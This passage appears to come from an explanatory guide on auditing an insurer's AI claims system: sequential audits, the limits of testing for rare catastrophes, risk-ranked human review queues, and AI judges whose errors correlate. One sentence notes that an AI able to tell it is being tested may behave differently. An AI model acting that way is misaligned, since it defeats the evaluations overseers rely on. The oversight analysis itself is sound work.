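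The simplest such test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, compares two error rates. The insurer could use its limit of 0.1% for serious errors and a rate of 0.02% that it considers good. Auditors who notice 75% of errors would report them in 0.075% of claims at the first rate and 0.015% at the second. They keep a running score that starts at 1:

1. When a claim has no serious error, they multiply the score by 0.99985/0.99925, or about 1.0006.
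2. When they find a serious error, they multiply it by 0.015/0.075, or 0.2.
3. They pass the AI if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditors check it. A run of about 5,000 clean claims is enough to pass, compared with 4,000 in an audit of fixed size, so being able to check the score at any time adds about 100 hours of work. Each serious error adds about 2,700 claims to the audit, but the auditors don't have to start again.

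They can also run the calculation in reverse to get an early warning. They would keep a second score, multiplying it by 5 for each serious error and dividing it by 1.0006 for each clean claim. The score would reach 20 if they found two serious errors in about the first 370 claims, or three in about the first 3,050. The insurer would then have good evidence, well before the end of the month, that the rate is above 0.02%.

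Election officials use the most developed form of sequential audit, the risk-limiting audit, which compares a reported election result with the paper ballots. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) describes the steps. Auditors break the result down into statements such as "Alice got more votes than Bob", then test each statement against ballots drawn at random. They stop when the evidence supports every statement. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result if the two differ. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected.

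*New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains ALPHA, a widely applicable test that keeps a running score for each statement. Auditors approve the result once every score has passed 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%. According to *Doing More With Less* (2025), the most efficient version of ALPHA is the same as Wald's test when each ballot can have only two possible values. *RiLACS* (2021) instead calculates an interval for the true result that stays valid after every ballot, and auditors can stop as soon as the whole interval agrees with the reported winner.

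Suppose the machine count shows Alice beating Bob 60% to 40%. Under Wald's test, each ballot for Alice multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5 and each one for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. If the count is right, auditors will typically need about 150 ballots. For a reported result of 52% to 48%, they will typically need about 3,700. The number of ballots needed depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters.

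The insurer can copy the running score but not the full hand count, so it has to decide in advance what else it will do if the score doesn't reach 20. Elections also have a fixed set of ballots, but the insurer has to start a new score whenever its AI changes. Shekhar and colleagues' method for auditing company accounts fits the insurer better in one respect, because it lets auditors sample by value and stop as soon as their estimate of the misstated money is precise enough.

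### Errors too rare for sampling

If the insurer's 20 reviewers did nothing but audits for a year, they would check 288,000 claims. If they found no catastrophic errors, the rate of such errors would probably be below 3/(288,000 × 0.75), or one in 72,000. For an AI that decides a million claims a month, there could still be up to about 14 a month. To show that there is probably no more than one a year, the reviewers would need 48 million audits with no catastrophic errors, which is four times the number of claims the AI decides in a year and would take them 167 years.

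So the insurer can't review a large enough sample to adequately limit an error that would be unacceptable even once in 72,000 decisions. For many systems, such errors include the worst ones, such as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records or a chatbot giving someone usable instructions for a biological weapon.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar limit for safety tests of AI models. If 100,000 independent tests produce no harmful outputs, that result at least halves the odds that a model has a particular rate of harmful outputs, rather than half that rate, only if the particular rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks regulators and developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

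Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from earlier fixes didn't make testing practical either. For one program, the extrapolation implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can claim only fairly modest levels of reliability on scientific grounds.

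Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than they operate. This could help with some AI agents. If software can recognise the catastrophe, for instance by checking whether the agent deleted a database, a developer can run millions of simulated tasks without using reviewer time. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the simulation matches real use, and an AI that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

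Testers can also search for failures by attacking the model. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers would need about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts to get as much evidence, if the unsafe model produced harm once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. An attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of its value, because an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models doesn't help testers distinguish them.

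Auditors can also try to forecast rare failures from more common warning signs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the statistics of extreme events to predict the worst case among new queries. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries predicted the risk in the other 70% well. However, the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so many of the "new" queries may have closely resembled ones already tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests extending such forecasts to billions of queries, which works only if the pattern in the test data continues far beyond what the testers observed.

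These methods make a catastrophe less likely to come as a surprise, but none of them can show that its probability is one in 12 million. The operator needs evidence about how the system is built to show that, such as proof that the hospital's AI agent has no permission to delete records and that a tested backup exists where the agent can't reach it. If the operator can't rule out the catastrophic action, a person should approve it each time, and the operator should keep such actions few enough for that person to check them properly.

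## Building a review queue ordered by risk

A random audit measures how often the insurer's AI makes errors, but it corrects very few of them. In 1,000 claims drawn at random, the AI will have decided about ten wrongly, and reviewers who catch three quarters of errors will correct seven or eight. If the insurer could select 1,000 claims of which a fifth were decided wrongly, the same 100 hours of review would correct about 150.

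Suppose it uses 100 of its 400 audit hours to review doubtful claims. Sampling by stratum makes up for nearly all the precision that the smaller audit loses. The doubtful claims join a queue with the 5,000 claims that always need a person and the 4,000 appeals. A person will review all 9,000 of those eventually, so their order affects only how long claimants wait, but a doubtful claim too far down the queue won't be reviewed at all.

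### Scoring each decision

To rank a decision, the insurer needs to estimate the chance that it is wrong, the harm an error would do, the chance that a review would prevent that harm, and the time a review takes. The insurer can estimate the last two by seeding errors and timing reviews, and the amount and type of claim roughly indicate the harm. The chance of error is the hardest to estimate, because the most convenient source is the AI's own confidence, which may be unreliable.

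A confidence score can put claims in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the claims that an insurer's AI scores as 1% likely to be wrong are wrong 1% of the time, but those it scores at 10% are wrong 40% of the time. Sorting by score alone would still put the claims most likely to be wrong first, but multiplying the score by the harm would understate the expected harm from the second group by a factor of four. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found that a standard correction brought every model's stated probabilities closer to the truth without changing any of its decisions. Human review helped more when a model's confidence ranked its errors well, but this kind of correction does little to improve that ranking.

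The way an organisation sets up the AI can also change the score a great deal. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran eight versions of the task, varying details such as whether the model saw examples or reasoned before answering. Accuracy against human coders was almost the same across versions, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied a rule that sent any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, which flagged 0.9% of answers in one version and 41.0% in another.

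For a million insurance claims, that is the difference between 9,000 reviews and 410,000. At six minutes each, the reviews would take 900 hours a month in the first case and 41,000 in the second.

In Yorke's standard version, the score was quite useful. The rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. But when the model reasoned step by step first, nearly every score was close to 1. The unflagged answers were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% overall, so a reviewer would have seen only about six of roughly 380 wrong answers.

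Yorke's software read the score at one point in the model's output, and when reasoning came first, that point may have come before the final answer, which could explain the result. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation could easily build a queue on a meaningless score without noticing, because the model's accuracy would still look normal. Yorke had no actual reviewers, and some of the human coding is debatable. For example, the coders put a question about a struggling women's refuge under law and crime, while three of the versions chose social welfare.

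A common alternative is to ask the AI several times and trust the answers that agree. All eight versions agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human coders' on 191 (21%) of them.

Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight but mostly let organisations choose the measures and thresholds. An organisation could truthfully say that people review its uncertain outputs whether they review 1% of all outputs or 40%. Before relying on a threshold, the insurer should apply it to a few thousand past claims with known answers and count the errors that would have gone unreviewed. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI's instructions.

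### Ranking by harm averted per minute

Since reviewers' time is the scarce resource, the insurer should rank each claim by

p × L × s / t

where p, L and s are the chance of error, the harm and the chance of preventing it, as in the test for prior review, and t is the review time in minutes. For three kinds of claim, with reviews that always prevent the harm, the results are:

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Review time | Expected harm averted | Per minute |
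|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 12 minutes | 2 | 0.17 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 3 minutes | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.5% | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 5 | 0.25 |

The rule puts the claims in the order B, C, A. Sorting by the chance of error gives B, A, C, and sorting by severity gives C, A, B. If 20 claims of each kind are waiting and one reviewer has three hours, a reviewer following the rule checks all 20 Bs and then six Cs, which averts an expected 50 units of harm. Sorting by severity averts 45, and sorting by the chance of error averts 40.

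The assumption that review always works favours C. If reviewers notice only 30% of the errors in C claims, C's value falls to 0.075 a minute and it drops to last place. When a claim is serious but reviewers are bad at checking it, it may need a specialist or a second reviewer more than a high place in an ordinary queue.

A claim also moves up the queue if it takes less time to review. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, notes that a risk score can direct moderators to a discussion without identifying which messages they need to read. A reply of "I agree" might support an insult or an objection to the insult, so the moderator has to find the earlier messages. The insurer could spare its reviewers this kind of search by linking each claim to the relevant invoice and policy clause. However, physicians in an earlier experiment found wrong answers harder to reject when a source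 seemed to support them.

Facebook used to have people review reported posts in chronological order. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) said the company now ranked posts by how fast they spread, how severe the harm would be and how likely they were to break the rules. Meta (2024) lists the same three factors and says reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild or clearly harmless.

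Review time isn't on that public list, but Facebook's engineers took it into account. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of the company's review queues. It measures a review's value by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes, which is close to the formula above.

How fast a post spreads matters because the harm grows while the post waits for review. For most insurance claims, such as one for a car repair, an extra hour's wait adds little harm, but a patient without insulin is worse off every hour. For claims that people will eventually review, L should be the harm that a longer wait would add.

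Meta also had to combine scores from many separate risk models, for nudity, hate speech and so on, whose numbers weren't comparable. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe its solution. A bandit method, named after slot machines, divides its attempts between options that have paid off and options it knows little about. Meta's version works roughly as follows:

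1. Each risk model scores a post.
2. The system rescales each score according to how severe posts with similar scores from that model have recently turned out to be.
3. It adds a margin where it has few recent reviews to go on, so that reviewers see enough of those posts to test the model.
4. It takes the highest rescaled score as the post's predicted severity and multiplies this by the predicted number of future views, plus a constant so that severe posts with small audiences still count.
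5. When a reviewer is free, the system gives them the post for which this value is changing fastest.
6. It updates the scales every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight.

Meta tested the method in August 2021 on about 2.1 million reviews, half of them ranked by the previous system. With the same reviewer capacity, the new ranking raised the total value of the reviewed posts by 13%. To match it, the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours a year, or roughly 540 people with the same checking hours as the insurer's reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the real gain could be small. The measure also relies on Meta's own forecasts of how many people would have seen each post.

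### Assigning claims to reviewers

Not every reviewer can check every claim. Meta says in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) that it first routes a post to reviewers with the right subject knowledge and language, then ranks it.

Each claim can't always go to the reviewer who is best at it, because the same person might be best at every type. Suppose one reviewer notices 90% of errors in medical claims and 80% in property claims, while a colleague notices 50% and 75%. If each has time for only one pile, and each pile contains 100 errors, the first reviewer should take the medical claims. Together they will then find 165 errors, compared with 130 if they swapped.

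*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to automate the assignment of fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, and can be trained on past cases that only one analyst reviewed. A solver then divides each batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Alves and colleagues set these limits per batch, for instance per day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much for a single day.

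The researchers tested the method in six scenarios, each with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five scenarios. In the sixth, that comparison was inconclusive, the method did no better than random assignment, and the models couldn't reliably predict which analysts would be right. Because the researchers designed the simulated analysts' error patterns, the insurer shouldn't count on the same gain from real people.

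Assigning claims by skill makes reviewers' records hard to compare, because a strong reviewer who gets all the hardest claims will have a worse record than a weak one who gets easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare reviewers fairly and the system can detect changes in performance.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the amount of work they have already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates how well each person handles different kinds of cases as the work proceeds, and keeps each person's workload within a long-run limit. The first method suits the insurer in the earlier example, whose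 reviewers missed far more errors once they had more than 80 claims a day.

### Waiting times and deadlines

For one reviewer with random arrivals, the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its review is

review time / (1 − share of time busy)

A six-minute review therefore takes 60 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 600 minutes at 99%. Reviewers who share a queue do much better, because a claim has to wait only when all of them are busy:

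| Share of time busy | One reviewer | Two sharing a queue | Twenty sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 60 minutes | 32 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 120 minutes | 62 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 600 minutes | 302 minutes | 34 minutes |

If only two of the insurer's 20 reviewers understand medical bills, medical claims face the waits in the middle column even when the other 18 have time to spare.

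A queue planned at full capacity fails because reviewers can't save idle time for busier hours. Suppose an average of ten claims arrive each hour and a reviewer can check exactly ten. If only seven arrive in one hour, the reviewer has nothing to do for 18 minutes. If 13 arrive in the next, three are left over, and the reviewer has no spare time later to clear them. Arrivals still averaged ten an hour, as the manager planned, but there is now a backlog, which tends to grow for as long as the plan stays the same.

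The figures in the table assume that reviewers take claims in order of arrival and that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly six minutes, the single reviewer at 90% would finish a claim an average of 33 minutes after it arrived, instead of 60. Surges in claims, which an insurer gets after every storm, make these times longer. Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook simulates its queues because it lacks the steady arrivals and sufficient reviewers that standard formulas assume.

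In one of Makhijani and colleagues' examples, a manager considers moving one queue of posts to a team in Texas. This would increase the team's work by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 of its 1,660 available hours. But the average time to finish a post would rise from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long. The simple formula predicts roughly an eightfold rise, so it gives a reasonable estimate even where its assumptions don't hold.

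The insurer's plan also fills all 2,400 hours, but 400 of these are for audits and doubtful claims, which can wait a few days. If reviewers always take appeals and mandatory reviews first, this urgent work takes only 83% of their time, and they can do the rest when no urgent work is waiting. The auditors must still finish the sample they drew, including the claims from busy weeks.

Each claim that a person must review also needs a deadline, set by the legal limit or by when the harm would become permanent, whichever comes first. Claims close to their deadline should move ahead of claims that can wait. The insurer can usually predict when it will miss deadlines. Its 20 reviewers have a total of 120 hours of checking time a day, so if 700 claims are due tomorrow and each takes 12 minutes, the work will take 140 hours and some claims will be late in any order.

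### Raising the bar when the queue is long

Many organisations send a case to a person whenever its risk score crosses a fixed threshold. Reviewers then run out of cases on quiet days, while errors just below the threshold go through unreviewed. The queue grows on busy days, and serious cases wait behind marginal ones.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a threshold that changes with the backlog. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds the delay it would cause other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In the insurer's case, suppose each waiting claim adds 0.25 to the estimated harm from delay when another of the same kind is sent. Reviewing a B claim averts one unit of expected harm, so the system sends it only while fewer than four Bs are waiting.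 It sends an A claim while fewer than eight As are waiting, and a C claim while fewer than 20 Cs are.

Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 rounds in which the number of reviewers regularly fell from nine to two. Their rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark. The five policies that ignored the length of the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changing number of reviewers. The simulation assumes that reviewers are always right and that the system has accurate information about how long each post will keep attracting views.

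*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that answer questions. The system sends an answer to an expert if the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the backlog and how much of the run is left. In tests on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could deal with each question before the next arrived, but a method that ignored the queue did much worse when experts were slower. This study also assumes that experts never make mistakes.

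### Errors that never reach the queue

In any queue ordered by risk, reviewers don't see the errors that the AI makes confidently. In an earlier example, a score put 20,000 of a million claims in a risky group that contained 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. The other 1,000 errors were among claims that looked safe, so reviewing the risky group more thoroughly would not reveal them.

The problem gets worse when the system learns from its reviewers. Meta says it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. If reviewers see only the cases where the system had low confidence, it gets no corrections for the mistakes it made with high confidence.

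Saketos and colleagues explain how a few early reviews can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time at some level of confidence. The first five answers that experts check will all be right about a third of the time. A system that relied on those five alone would estimate the accuracy at 100%, stop sending such answers to experts and never get the reviews needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 rounds, five correct answers out of five would give an estimate of only 7%, and it would take about 125 in a row to raise it to 90%.

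In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds, reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 posts of one kind. There were two kinds of post, each with its own queue, and reviewers always took the next post from the longer queue. The learning method favoured kinds of post that it had little data on, as Meta's does, but the other kind's queue was always longer. The system therefore never learned that 95% of the unreviewed kind were harmful, and it misclassified them throughout. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by adding a priority queue, which holds only one post at a time, for kinds of post that the system can't yet classify.

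Both remedies send fewer cases to people once the system has learned enough, which is efficient if the AI and the cases stay the same. An insurer whose AI and claims keep changing needs to permanently reserve a fixed number of reviews for claims chosen at random, regardless of their score. Its monthly audit of 3,000 claims drawn from all decisions already does this. Anyone who uses the queue's results for training or estimation has to account for risky claims having been more likely to be selected.

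An organisation without an audit would have to use part of its review queue for random checks. If the insurer moved 100 of its 1,000 doubtful-claim reviews to random claims, it would correct about 15 fewer errors in the risky group and probably find no more than one elsewhere, but it would learn whether the score still works. Random checks correct few confident errors directly, since 3,000 checks would include only about three of the 1,000 confident errors, but those three may reveal a fault that the insurer can search for in other claims.

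People outside the organisation also learn how the queue works. If the insurer reviews every repair above $5,000, a dishonest garage can split a $5,200 repair into two bills of $2,600. Avadhanula and colleagues report that people who post prohibited content also try to evade detection. After a European football championship final, for example, users directed racist abuse at Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts, and Meta had to add a special risk model to catch these posts.

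Checking a random sample of claims makes it risky to pad bills even when they stay under a known threshold. If auditors check 3,000 of a million claims and notice 75% of errors, a single padded bill has about a 1 in 440 chance of being caught. But a garage that pads 100 bills a month has a 20% chance of being caught in the first month and a 93% chance within a year. The insurer can also add up each garage's bills before applying the threshold, which would defeat the simplest form of splitting a large bill into smaller ones.

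### Cases that wait forever

In a strict ranking, a claim near the bottom can wait indefinitely because new claims keep arriving above it. If the insurer has already paid a doubtful claim, the only consequence is that nobody reviews it. But a patient whose operation is on hold until a person approves it might never get an answer.

An ageing rule raises a claim's priority the longer it waits. The insurer could multiply each claim's score by 1 + w/10, where w is the number of days it has waited. An A claim starts at 0.17, matches a new C claim after five days and matches a new B claim after ten. A simpler method is to reserve perhaps a tenth of each day for the oldest claims. Lykouris and Weng mention that Meta's system may divide reviewers' time between queues by percentage for the same reason.

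Ageing rules work only if reviewers can keep up with the claims that enter the queue. If they can't, the backlog grows until most of the waiting claims are old, and reviewers handle old minor claims while new serious ones wait. The insurer would then end up reviewing claims roughly in order of arrival, with long delays for everyone. It would have to send fewer claims to the queue or add review capacity.

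## Using AI reviewers to stretch human capacity

An insurer that can't hire enough reviewers could have a second AI check the first one's decisions, and have its people check the second AI. This is the main alternative to limiting volume. The second AI can read all million claims for far less than people would cost. Pinterest uses AI to label over a million items a day when it measures how common banned content is, and Dobi and colleagues report that each label costs about 95% less than human review.

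An AI reviewer, which researchers usually call a judge, can pick out suspect decisions for people to check. It can also label decisions so that a smaller human audit measures the error rate as accurately as a larger one would.

### Filtering decisions for people

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 80% of the insurer's 10,000 wrong decisions and 2% of its 990,000 correct ones. It would then flag 27,800 claims, of which 8,000, or 29%, are wrong. The insurer has 100 hours for doubtful claims, enough to check 1,000, so its reviewers would correct about 216 errors, compared with 150 when a fifth of the doubtful claims were wrong. Checking every flagged claim would take 2,780 hours, the work of 23 more reviewers.

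Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the AI reviewer flagged every wrong decision and still flagged 2% of correct ones, human reviewers would correct about 250 errors in the same 100 hours. If it flagged 80% of wrong decisions but only 0.2% of correct ones, they would correct about 600.

The false alarm rate also determines whether the AI reviewer could overturn decisions by itself. At 2%, it would fix 8,000 errors but overturn 19,800 correct decisions. At 0.2%, it would still fix 8,000 errors but overturn only 1,980 correct decisions, which would be a large net gain.

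MagicSchool AI, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how its AI judges flagged 140,000 failures in six months. A second model failed to corroborate 94% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some, but the flags were clearly wasting analysts' time. The company made three changes:

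- It ran the same judge up to five times on a case and alerted analysts only if every run found a failure.
- It chose the best model for each kind of failure.
- It rewrote the instructions so that judges flagged only clear, material failures.

On a set of test cases, 24 of the old judges' 4,002 flags were right, compared with 43 of the new judges' 88. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures the company had written to test them. But those failures were deliberately obvious, and one judge was tested on only 12 of them, so its true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. Requiring all five runs to agree can also make a judge miss subtle failures. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching a failure, all five would catch it only 59% of the time.

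The insurer's filter leaves 2,000 errors among the 972,200 claims it doesn't flag, so the insurer still needs its random audit.

### Combining AI labels with a human sample

The second use starts with that random audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted labels with many AI labels without assuming anything about the AI's accuracy. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

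average AI label over all decisions + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 2.78% of all claims. In a random sample of 3,000 it flags 3.0%, while people find 1.1% wrong. The average difference is −1.9 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.78% − 1.9%, or 0.88%. This is lower than the 1.1% that people found, because the sample contained more flagged claims than the month as a whole and so probably contained more errors too.

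But the adjustment is too large, because most flags are false alarms. With the insurer's figures, the basic formula would make 3,000 human checks about as informative as 1,380 checks without the AI. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by multiplying every AI label by a weight, λ, chosen to suit the quality of the labels. The best λ here is about 0.29, roughly the share of flagged claims that are really wrong, and the estimate becomes 1.04%. If the AI's labels were worthless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be about the same as the insurer's ordinary audit gives.

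Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with the best weight and a very large number of AI labels, the human labels needed for a given precision fall to a share of

1 − r²

of the original number, where r is the correlation between the AI's labels and people's. At r = 0.9 the share is 19%, so the insurer's 3,000 audits would shrink to 570. At r = 0.3 it is 91%, and the insurer would still need 2,730.

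Adding more AI ratings doesn't remove this limit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that needs the precision of 200 human ratings, where the r² between AI and human ratings is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings, the study needs only 65 human ones, but it will still need 60 however many AI ratings it adds. Kim also recommends having people rate more of the cases where the AI predicts human ratings poorly, which saves up to 12.9% of the human work in one design.

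As in an ordinary audit, the insurer still has to adjust the estimate for errors that people miss. People should label the sample without seeing the AI reviewer's labels, because the sample couldn't correct those labels if people simply agreed with them.

### Why rare errors save so little work

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the AI reviewer seldom raises one. Those false alarms then account for most of the variation in its labels, which pulls r down. For an AI reviewer that flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones, the results are:

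| Share of decisions that are wrong | Share of flags that are right | r | Human checks still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 0.82 | 33% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.72 | 48% |
| 1% | 29% | 0.47 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.17 | 97% |

The insurer could cut its audit for errors of any size, which affect 1% of claims, from 3,000 claims to about 2,330 and save 67 hours a month. It would save almost no time on an audit for serious errors.

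A much better AI reviewer would help, but people would still have to do much of the checking. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the AI wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. If that AI caught 90% of violations, people would have to do 57% of the original checks.

Some methods estimate how often the AI reviewer is wrong and use that to infer the true error rate from its flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to turn a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the share of flagged cases. For the insurer's AI reviewer, a limit of 0.1% on serious errors becomes a limit of 2.078% on flags. But the reviewer would flag 2% of claims even if none contained a serious error, so the two cases differ by only 0.078 percentage points. To measure the false alarm rate that precisely, people would have to check roughly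 87,000 claims. A plain audit could support the same limit with only 3,000 claims, if the checks were perfect and found no serious errors. For errors this rare, the insurer would do better to treat flags as a risk score and have auditors check flagged claims at a higher rate.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when an AI reviewer is no better than the system it checks, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Savings can be larger where the AI does better. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), researchers needed between about 250 and 750 human labels instead of 1,000, depending on what they were estimating.

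### How well AI judges agree with experts

An AI reviewer that approved every claim would agree with the insurer's experts 99% of the time, because 99% of decisions are correct. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A reviewer that approves everything catches no errors, even if it usually agrees with human reviewers. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge labelled all 105 descriptions faithful. Its labels matched human labels in 102 cases, but it missed all three inaccurate descriptions.

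Recent AI judges agree closely with humans on some tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators 90% to 93% of the time (κ between 0.82 and 0.88) on whether answers recalled facts completely. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

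They do much worse on others. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared how specialists and AI judges ranked AI tools that answer doctors' questions. On a scale where 1 means the judge ranked the tools in the same order as the specialists and −1 means the reverse order, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.200. A jury of models scored −0.067. But the judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best.

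An AI reviewer's good score on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, and one model ranked fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another. Two judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so getting the same verdict twice doesn't show that it is right. An insurer might reasonably trust an AI reviewer to compare an invoice with a payment limit, but it would need separate evidence before trusting the same model to judge whether an operation was necessary.

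### Favouring familiar answers

A claims AI and its reviewer may run on the same underlying model, which could make the reviewer too lenient. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 places. Giving the models a scoring guide didn't remove the bias, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

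This comparison uses other AI judges as its standard, so it can't show whose ranking was right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for real differences in quality and found no significant preference for a judge's own model family, but it covered only three answer generators and used different tasks and models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that did find a family preference, including one that adjusted for quality. An insurer can test for this directly by having people review a sample of the decisions its AI reviewer approved.

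### Errors that two checkers share

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the claims AI's 10,000 errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of the errors (10% × 10%), or 100. If they miss exactly the same errors, 1,000 get past both, and the second reviewer catches none that the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between misses is c, the share that both miss is

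p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% + 9% × c:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 460 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

Measured correlations between AI models' mistakes are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models whether claims were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' mistakes, after adjusting for a tendency to answer yes. Reading the models' internal activations instead gave more accurate verdicts, but the mistakes were at least as correlated. On one activation-based measure, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that share rose slightly. Choosing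 a more accurate reviewer may therefore matter more than choosing one from another company.

Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine votes carried as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

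independent ones. This is the same loss that auditors suffer when they check many claims from one hospital. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, which may make the result worse than it would be for insurance claims.

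Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

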